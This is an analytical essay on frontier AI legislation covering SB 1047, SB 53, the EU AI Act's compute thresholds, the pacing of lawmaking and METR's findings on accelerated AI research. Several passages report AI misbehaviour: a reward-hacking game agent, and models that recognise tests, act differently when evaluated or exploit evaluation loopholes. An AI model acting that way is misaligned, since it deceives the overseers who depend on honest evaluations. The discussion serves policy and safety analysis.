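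Existing law works less well when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets has a one in a thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $50 million. If it cared only about money, it wouldn't spend $100 million on a safeguard that removed the risk.

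Existing law may also not cover a dangerous act until it has harmed someone. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think it would probably have been legal to release a similar model to the public without warning. They add that nobody would leave the sale of nuclear weapons to the market, and that people who favor a hands-off approach tacitly assume AI will never be comparably powerful. Dickinson does accept rare, modest and general changes to the law. The hands-off position is convincing for fraud, defamation and ordinary product failures, where a court can put a price on the harm and the company can pay it, but it offers little for the catastrophes that concern frontier AI legislators.

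### Acting early on precaution

Parson argues that if serious harm could happen while legislators wait for better knowledge, they should be willing to control too much at first, as long as they can loosen or tighten the rules later. Nuclear power and civil aviation show how this can work. Engineers couldn't calculate every way a reactor or aircraft might fail, so they added several layers of protection, and the small number of operators made both industries easier to monitor. In the 1970s biologists paused some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, then resumed it under stricter laboratory rules.

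Frontier AI also has few developers, which makes precaution easier. But Parson lists AI among the technologies defined so loosely that a law can easily cover the wrong things.

Too much caution can also kill people. Parson cites an estimate that coal-fired power caused 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010, compared with about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths projected from the Chernobyl disaster. Winter and Bullock argue that a strict precautionary rule, requiring developers to prove a technology safe before proceeding, would block AI that might prevent a pandemic or a war. They also expect authoritarian countries to continue the research. These are strong arguments against a ban and are relevant to proposals to slow AI development as a whole, but they are much weaker against a compulsory test that delays a release by a few weeks.

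California's SB 1047 was a serious attempt to act early. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a protocol for testing whether the model could cause a "critical harm". The main critical harms were:

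- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it

If the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, the developer would not have been allowed to release it or use it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. Yearly outside audits would have started in January 2026.

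Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a model's size and cost are poor guides to its danger. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a "false sense of security", and that large models would face strict standards even for basic tasks. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, replied that catastrophic threats might appear quickly and called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble".

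The objection about cost soon gained some support. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and Winter and Bullock report that the final training run for its base model apparently cost less than $6 million. Under SB 1047, a state agency could have revised the compute threshold starting in 2027, but changing the $100 million threshold would have required new legislation.

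After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report shaped SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which analyzes an earlier version of the bill, calls it narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. Newsom signed the final version in September 2025, even though it also uses 10^26 operations to decide which developers it covers. A crude threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company covered unnecessarily only has to produce some documents. But the law still misses any dangerous model below the threshold, a problem Newsom cited when he vetoed SB 1047.

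### Building capacity before deciding

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and prepare to regulate well later. Their argument has four assumptions:

- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such AI will be able to do or how best to govern it.
- Its military uses will make some government oversight inevitable.
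- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

In terms of the inequality above, collecting information brings K forward, and hiring experts and creating flexible legal powers in advance shortens D.

Winter and Bullock's programme includes confidential reports to government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of models, better security against theft, and legal definitions that an agency can update. Most of this would cost companies little. Under a federal reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send an email every few months. The strategy is "radical" because it would let governments spend almost without limit on such preparations. Given the stakes, they think even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted would be worth its cost.

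One objection is that a government with new powers will be tempted to use and perhaps abuse them. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out broader emergency powers. They cite a contract dispute in which, in their view, the US government appeared to punish Anthropic with powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies.

But an agency that knows a model is dangerous can't stop its release unless a statute allows it to. If Congress grants the power now, a later administration may abuse it. If Congress waits, the agency will depend on a legislature that enacted only 27 bills in 2023, as Winter and Bullock themselves point out. They suggest rules that take effect automatically when a specified event occurs. This would shorten the delay, but legislators would have to describe the event in advance, which requires some of the foresight the strategy was meant to do without.

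### Disclosure first, binding rules later

Anthropic followed a similar plan, although it is one of the companies that binding rules would restrict. Amodei argues that a detailed law written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks. Disclosure would let scientists and the public watch the risks develop, and legislators could later use that evidence to write well-targeted rules. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois.

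By June 2026 Amodei considered the risks "clearly here", mainly because of what Mythos Preview had revealed about cybersecurity. Amodei now wanted qualified outsiders to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release, under a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. Amodei welcomed governments' growing willingness to act, but worried that their early measures were at least a year behind AI's progress.

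The weakness of this plan is that nobody said beforehand what evidence would justify moving from disclosure to binding rules. A company that supports disclosure until it judges the risks clear can meanwhile operate without binding limits, which is a reason to be suspicious of its timing. In Anthropic's favour, it asked for the limits when its own model was the leading example of the danger. But that also means the decisive evidence came from one company's model, and Amodei does not credit it to the new disclosure laws, of which only California's was in force by then.

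### What waiting achieved

About twenty months passed between the veto and Amodei's essay. Comparing the proposals gives some idea of what people learned in that time.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) | Amodei's proposal (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Models above a compute threshold |
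| Dangers | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by a model acting largely alone | Much the same, plus a model evading its developer's control | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research |
| Testing | By the developer, with a yearly outside audit | By the developer, under its own framework | By a qualified third party |
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release them | Developer publishes its risk assessment | Government may block or reverse the release |

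SB 1047 already covered most of the dangers on Amodei's list. It required developers to consider whether a model could help create another model in a way that might lead to a critical harm, which is close to the worry about automated research. Legislators therefore learned little from waiting about which catastrophes to prevent. Researchers did gain time to develop better tests, and California avoided a cost threshold that would have gone out of date within months. But the legislature could have avoided that problem in 2024 by letting an agency revise the cost figure along with the compute figure. Such a law would have fit Collingridge's advice better than either the bill or the veto.

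The time lost has not yet led to a catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 described. Anthropic chose not to offer Mythos Preview to the general public, but a less careful company could have released it. SB 1047 might well have made it illegal to release such a model without adequate safeguards.

Amodei suggests that stronger laws were hardly possible earlier because most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. That may be true of Congress, but California's legislature passed a binding bill in August 2024, which failed only because the governor vetoed it. California seems to have lost more than it gained by waiting. It could have had binding rules for nearly two years by now, and SB 53 still does not forbid developers from releasing a model they know to be dangerous.

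## Rules that rely on measurable stand-ins

California's legislators wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 because some AI models may be dangerous. Nobody can measure a model's danger directly, so both bills rely on the number of operations used to train it. That number is a proxy, something measurable that a rule uses in place of what lawmakers care about. Most rules contain at least one proxy. A minimum driving age, for example, is a proxy for maturity.

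In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, Winter and Bullock use "misspecification", a term from AI research, for cases where a proxy stops matching the purpose behind it. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would have to race well to score. The program instead learned to steer in tight circles and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and never finishing the course.

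A law can go wrong in much the same way. It has a purpose, a text, and an effect that depends on how officials and courts apply the text. A law is misspecified when its effect fails to serve its purpose. Winter and Bullock illustrate this with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's famous rule, "no vehicles in the park". If the rule's only purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because it also bans electric cars. If its purpose is to prevent loud music, it is under-inclusive, because people can still carry speakers into the park. The text is the same in both cases, so judging the rule requires knowing its purpose.

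Misspecification differs from vagueness. A court can decide whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but that won't make the rule better at preventing fumes. A rule can also work well at first and get worse, as this one might once visitors start flying drones.

### Supercomputer export controls

In the 1990s the US government wanted to stop certain countries from buying computers that could help them design missiles and nuclear weapons. It used speed as a proxy for that capability, and from 1991 its controls applied to any machine that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second.

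Computers improved so quickly that the government had to keep raising the limit. It rose to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, then three times in 2000, to 20,000 million, 28,000 million and 85,000 million. The last limit was about 436 times the first, an average of nearly one doubling a year for nine years. Without these increases, American companies would have lost sales of fairly ordinary machines that foreign customers could buy elsewhere.

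In the late 1990s engineers learned to link many commercial computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, a problem that raising the limit could not solve. A hundred machines rated at 1,000 million operations per second have a combined rating of 100,000 million, which exceeds even the final limit, though each machine is far below it. A limit low enough to cover the individual machines would have restricted computers that anyone could buy in a shop. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006, and Winter and Bullock estimate that the controls were badly misspecified for nearly seven years.

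They also think the controls worked at first, so the case doesn't show that numerical limits are useless. The government's main mistake was to keep adjusting the number after speed had stopped being a useful measure.

### Definitions that missed their target

The Audio Home Recording Act failed because of how it defined a recording. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common and required their makers to pay royalties, but the definition excluded recordings stored on objects that also held computer programs, such as hard drives. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the act did not cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because the Rio copied music from a hard drive. The judges recognised that any manufacturer could now avoid the act by passing music through a computer, but they thought the wording left them no choice.

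The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbade countries to place nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would enter an orbital path and come down before completing a circuit, so it was never technically in orbit. The United States improved its early-warning systems in response, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to ban such missiles explicitly.

America's first law on driverless cars, which Nevada passed in 2011, defined autonomous vehicles too broadly. The definition also covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. Legislators probably find out sooner when a law covers too much than when it covers too little, because companies that are wrongly covered have a reason to complain, while those wrongly left out have a reason to keep quiet.

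Winter and Bullock chose these cases to illustrate how misspecification happens, and they acknowledge that they have not compared new technologies with older ones. The cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often misspecification occurs.

### Compute thresholds

AI laws mostly use training compute as a proxy. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Those models face the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI. SB 53 uses 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which suggests its drafters knew that the same amount of compute could mean different levels of danger.

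Compute has advantages as a proxy. Models have tended to improve predictably as developers use more compute to train them. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that compute is easy to quantify and detect, that suppliers can deny it to a buyer, and that few companies make the chips. A developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, but may not know what the model can do until afterwards.

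### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

Suppose that when a law passes, a worrying capability takes exactly T operations, and legislators sensibly set the threshold at T. If better algorithms and data then cut the requirement by a factor of g each year, after t years the capability takes

C(t) = T / g^t.

If g is above 1, the compute needed to reach the capability drops below the threshold T almost immediately and keeps falling. Meanwhile, cheaper chips and bigger budgets let more developers exceed T.

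Estimates of g range from about 3 to 60. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of roughly 3 or 4, and Genewein and colleagues also use about 3. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, arrives at 60, which means the requirement halves every two months.

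The table below uses values of 3 and 10 for g. It assumes that the threshold and the largest training run when the law passes are both 10^26 operations, and that a run of that size costs $100 million. The growth rates for the last two columns come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023.

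| Years since the law passed | Operations for the same capability, g = 3 | Operations for the same capability, g = 10 | Largest training run | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 5 × 10^26 | $67 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 | $45 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^28 | $30 million |
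| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 10^21 | 3.1 × 10^29 | $14 million |

If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations drops below even the EU's threshold of 10^25 after about two years and one month. At a factor of 10 it takes one year, and at a factor of 50 about seven months.

These figures are uncertain. Companies often don't disclose their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend. Epoch AI also suggests that much of the measured progress comes from better data, and that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment, a modern model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds generally, small computers will gain a given capability later than the formula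 predicts. Still, the compute requirement is almost certainly falling, and even at the low estimate of 2, it halves every year.

Critics of compute thresholds tend to emphasise that they cover too many models. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that many more models than legislators intended have already passed the thresholds or soon will. In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic that set a threshold of 10^25. He predicted that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The growth in training compute supports part of this complaint. A company that trains with a hundredth of the leaders' compute, and increases it as fast as they do, passes today's frontier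 in just under three years.

A model that passes a threshold of 10^26 training operations in year five will usually be more capable than one that passed it in year zero, because its developer has better methods. If legislators were right to worry about the earlier model, they should normally worry about the later one too, unless it does something narrow, such as generating video, or society has developed defences in the meantime. Covering too many models is a much bigger problem if the law is meant to cover only the few companies at the frontier.

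Legislators therefore have to choose between the two purposes, which require opposite changes to the threshold. Over three years, a threshold of 10^26 should rise to about 1.3 × 10^28 to keep covering only the frontier, or fall to 3.7 × 10^24, if g is 3, to keep covering a fixed dangerous capability. The second threshold is more than 3,000 times smaller than the first. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is concerned with catastrophic danger, argues for lowering thresholds as algorithms improve, while Sacks wants to limit the rules to true frontier companies.

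SB 53 mixes the two purposes. Legislators wanted it to prevent catastrophes, but according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must review the definition each year so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". If the review did exactly this, the threshold would keep rising, and the law would stop covering more and more models with today's capabilities.

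### What training compute leaves out

Developers can also obtain a capable model without repeating the computation that first produced it. In distillation, they train a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. At that ratio, the student of a model trained with 10^26 operations would need about 3 × 10^24, which is below the thresholds in both California and the EU. DistilBERT is small and old, so the ratio may differ for frontier models.

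SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold, so a developer can't avoid the law by dividing one model's training into stages. But its definition doesn't mention the compute that went into a separate teacher model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training, although it can change what a model will do for its users.

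A model's capabilities also depend on how much compute it uses after training. It can work through a problem at length, or produce many answers and select the best. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including spending more compute on each answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that would otherwise need 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the model does more work on each answer. None of the thresholds Ansari reviews counts this work.

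The extra computation makes each answer more expensive, which limits how widely a company can offer it. The expense is a much weaker obstacle for someone who needs only one dangerous answer. If an ordinary answer costs 10 cents, one that takes a thousand times as much computation costs $100.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a combined measure that adds the logarithms of both kinds of compute:

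score = a · log(training compute) + b · log(running compute),

where a and b are weights. If the weights are equal, a hundredfold increase in running compute makes up for a hundredfold reduction in training compute. This would measure capability better, but it would be harder to use in a law. Customers often decide how long a model works on a problem, so a developer couldn't calculate the score before release. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't control the running compute at all.

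### Revenue, spending and adjustable thresholds

The simplest way to protect small companies is to add a financial test, such as SB 53's revenue requirement of $500 million. An earlier version of the bill set it at $100 million, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recommended to avoid overburdening start-ups. A revenue test answers much of Sacks's objection, but it does nothing about dangerous models below the compute threshold. It also creates a gap, because a new laboratory could raise $2 billion from investors and train a frontier model before it had any sales.

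A spending test would cover that laboratory. A Michigan bill, HB 4668, does not use compute and applies to any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. But a fixed spending limit goes out of date even faster than a compute threshold, because chips are getting cheaper too. SB 1047's cost threshold would have moved in the wrong direction, rising each year with inflation, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

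Legislators can instead let an agency change the threshold. If the agency updates it every n years, the threshold can be wrong by a factor of up to g^n just before each update. With yearly updates, that is a factor of 3 if g is 3, or 10 if g is 10. A legislature could also write an automatic reduction into the law, but nobody knows g to within a factor of ten, so the automatic threshold would soon be wrong too.

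The EU's experience shows that the power to update thresholds is not enough to keep them current. The AI Act instructs the European Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission had still not committed to an update in April 2026, although experts and EU governments had asked for one and dozens of models were about to pass the 10^25 threshold. A review was among its priorities for the year. The Commission may have good reason to hesitate, because companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them.

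California's legislators kept the power to update SB 53's definition of a covered developer. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general do so by regulation, but as the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains, under the final bill the Department of Technology may only advise the legislature. The department's first recommendations are due by January 2027. Leaving updates to the legislature prevents officials from quietly widening the law, but every change will need another bill.

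### Purpose clauses and general standards

Winter and Bullock recommend that legislatures state each law's purpose in its text and instruct courts to interpret every provision accordingly. They concede that there is little empirical evidence about whether purpose clauses work, although some important court decisions have relied on them. Such a clause might have helped the judges in the Rio case, who had to interpret a definition. It would help much less with a compute threshold, since a court is unlikely to read 10^26 as 10^25 because the legislature was worried about pathogens. There, it would mainly help the officials who review the number decide whether to raise or lower it.

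Legislators could also do without a proxy. American antitrust law has lasted since 1890 with a broad ban on agreements "in restraint of trade". Dickinson and Frazier would rely on similarly general standards for AI, such as reasonable care. If legislators must write detailed statutes, Dickinson and Frazier want those statutes to expire unless renewed, and to take effect only once an agency can enforce them.

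General wording can also be misspecified. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to use a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this covers people who use a work computer for personal reasons against company policy, and prosecutors charged several people on that basis before courts narrowed the law. Courts also usually apply a standard of reasonable care only after the harm, a weakness it shares with existing law.

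### Capability tests and Goodhart's law

Legislators care about what a model can do, so they could have someone test it. The AI Act already allows this in part. Article 51, as reproduced by Prighter, lets the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model because of its capabilities or impact, however little compute its training took. This is the most direct answer to under-inclusion, but the Commission hasn't given it much priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note postponed further work on the criteria for systemic risk.

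A test score is also a proxy, and developers have a reason to manipulate it. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that once people know how they are being measured, they work to improve the measurement instead of what it is supposed to track. This is now known as Goodhart's law. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, wrote software that recognised when a car was undergoing an emissions test and changed how the engine ran until the test was over.

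*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI oversight is especially vulnerable to this. Developers compete on public benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data, as OpenAI disclosed in its report on GPT-4. A model may also learn to behave differently when tested, without anyone intending it. The essay recommends using several measures that constrain one another, hiring evaluators with different incentives, and giving every major evaluation framework an expiry date.

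The essay overstates its case when it describes models as adapting to an evaluation while it is under way. Developers normally fix a model's weights before testing it, so the model can't permanently learn from a test unless someone later trains it on the questions or similar ones. Examiners can slow a test's decay considerably by keeping the questions secret and replacing them often.

Secrecy helps less when a model can recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, and that models also exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Volkswagen's deception came to light after researchers measured exhaust from cars on the road. The equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use, but such monitoring is still underdeveloped, according to a March 2026 report by the US National Institute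 of Standards and Technology cited in the essay.

Companies can also manipulate compute thresholds, for example by stopping a training run just below the limit. How tempting this is depends on what the law requires above the limit. Few developers would accept a weaker model to avoid publishing a safety framework, but many might accept one to avoid a long delay or a possible ban.

### Compute as a first screen

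Crude rules have a good defence. Winter and Bullock cite the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's comparison of "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50, but drivers know what the limit means and police can measure a car's speed. These advantages usually justify restricting a few safe drivers.

When California's Department of Technology reviews SB 53's definitions, it must prefer ones that are simple, that let developers know before training whether they are covered, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does fairly well on all three, while a capability test fails the second because there is no model to test before training.

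A law can use training compute to determine which models need testing, and the test results to determine what the developer must do next. Amodei's proposal has this structure, and Ansari also considers training compute useful as a first screen. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, of which ten are dangerous, and a reliable test costs $2 million per model. Testing every model costs $400 million and finds all ten. If a compute threshold selects 40 models, including nine of the dangerous ones, testing costs $80 million and misses one.

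If better algorithms later allow developers to build five of the ten dangerous models below the threshold, the regulator still spends $80 million testing 40 models but finds only five dangerous ones. The regulator can't detect this problem from its own records. It would be worth spending another $40 million to test 20 of the 160 models below the threshold, chosen at random, to check whether the threshold needs to come down. With five dangerous models among the 160, it would have about an even chance of finding at least one in the first year.

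A November 2026 report from California's government recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If legislators applied these duties to every developer, no model would be exempt because it used little compute, but small companies would have to pay for tests that most of their models don't need.

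Lowering the threshold also stops working eventually. *The Closing Window* warns that compute-based rules would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that sustains 10^14 operations per second performs 10^21 in just under four months. If the compute needed to train a model with a given capability fell tenfold each year, it would drop from 10^26 operations to 10^21 in five years. If it fell threefold each year, that would take about ten and a half years. Even then, a single card might not have enough memory to train the model. A threshold of 10^21 would apply to anyone who could run a good gaming computer for a few months, and no agency could inspect them all.

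## The speed of lawmaking and the speed of AI

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. The legal scholar Gary Marchant helped popularise the term in a 2011 book. It differs from the Collingridge dilemma, which is partly about ignorance, because a legislature can know exactly which rule it wants and still bring it in too late. Better forecasts would reduce ignorance, but they wouldn't shorten the hearings, votes and preparation that a new rule requires.

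Congress's response to faked sexual images was late in this way. Journalists were reporting on them by December 2017, and hardly anyone in Congress defended them. The House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 in April 2025, and platforms had until May 2026, almost eight and a half years after the first reports, to set up a process for removing the images. Some of the delay was useful, because legislators needed time to hear objections from civil liberties groups, which worried that platforms would also take down lawful material.

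In his June 2026 essay, Amodei contrasted AI's "lightning pace" with legislation that "moves very slowly", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. That contrast can be roughly quantified.

### How far AI advances before a law takes effect

Let L be a law's lag, the number of months between its formal proposal and the date it takes effect. If some measure of AI capability doubles every d months, then during the lag it grows by a factor of

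2^(L/d).

SB 53 took about 12 months, from its introduction in January 2025 until it took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act took 64 months, from the European Commission's draft in April 2021 to August 2026, when the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

The best-known measure of AI capability is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of the tasks that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the same tasks take skilled people. METR used to estimate that the time horizon doubled every 7 months. Using METR's updated figures for 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months.

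| Law and period | Lag in months | Growth if d = 7 | Growth if d = 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures on generative AI, April to August 2023 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| SB 53, January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | 3.3 | 10 |
| SB 1047's introduction to SB 53 in force, February 2024 to January 2026 | 23 | 10 | 83 |
| ChatGPT's release to EU enforcement powers, November 2022 to August 2026 | 45 | 86 | 5,600 |
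| EU AI Act, April 2021 to August 2026 | 64 | 565 | 215,000 |

The last figure is much too high because it applies the recent rate to years when progress was slower. If the time horizon doubled every 7 months until the end of 2023 and every 3.6 months after that, it grew roughly 10,000-fold while the EU was making its law and preparing to enforce it.

How fast lawmaking looks also depends heavily on the starting date. SB 53 looks quick partly because California had already debated SB 1047 for most of 2024. The 64 months somewhat overstate the EU's lag on general-purpose models, because the 2021 draft had no duties for them. The Council, which represents EU governments, was discussing such duties by May 2022, and lawmakers wrote the current ones after ChatGPT appeared. Developers also had to comply from August 2025, a year before anyone could fine them.

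None of these factors measures danger. A model that handles tasks ten times as long isn't ten times as likely to help someone make a pathogen, and most of METR's tasks involve software and have clear answers. Time horizons are also becoming harder to measure. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, written when the longest time horizon was 12 hours, reports that METR could not measure much beyond that because longer tasks are increasingly expensive to build and check.

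A long lag also does little damage to a law that doesn't depend on what AI can do, such as the law against fraud. The lag matters most for rules that specify a compute threshold, a list of dangers or a particular kind of test, because these are based on the technology as it was when legislators wrote them.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks. This is the best evidence from inside a frontier developer, and it is evidence against the prediction in *METR Time Horizons* that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027.

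Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Its main public measurement is an Anthropic index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

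Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. At 1.9, Anthropic now makes as much progress in the 12 months a law might take as it once made in about 23 months. At 1.4, the equivalent is about 17 months. A legislature working at the same speed as before is therefore falling further behind, by an unknown amount.

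METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself, since Anthropic's models now do much of the work of building their successors. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much this speeds up researchers' work. A model's capability depends on both training compute and methods, so doubling overall progress through better methods alone means finding them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is about ten times, because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

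Karthik Tadepalli disputes the 80%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) calculates that counting this separately brings AI's share below half. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's argument concerns computing power for experiments. Legislators designing a speed limit should restrict the use of new models in research if AI labour is responsible for the acceleration, but a cap on computing power for research would do more if experiments are responsible.

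Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

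The assessment also shows how a law already in force can fall behind. Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", roughly a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework but lets the company judge when it has crossed a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, basing this on what it expected from future models.

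### Whether capability sets the pace of effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects depends more on how fast people and organisations change. A hospital can't use a better model to diagnose patients until it has tested the model, trained its staff, changed its procedures and decided who is responsible for mistakes. If they are right, the law mainly has to keep up with changes in organisations like hospitals, which are also slow.

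The electrification of American factories supports this. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power around 1900 and passed half only in the early 1920s. Owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came from rearranging whole factories around many small motors, which often meant waiting for a new building.

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that most disagreement about AI policy now stems from different views on how fast AI will transform the world after it matches human abilities. Many people who aren't very worried about catastrophe expect AI to match human abilities soon but to take a long time to transform the physical world.

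The slow-diffusion argument is convincing for hiring, medicine, schools and most other uses of AI, where legislators probably have years to see what goes wrong. It is weaker for the harms that frontier AI laws target. A criminal looking for flaws in a hospital's software has no procedures to change before using AI, and needs only one capable model. AI research also has unusually few organisational obstacles, because the people who build a new model can start using it the same day.

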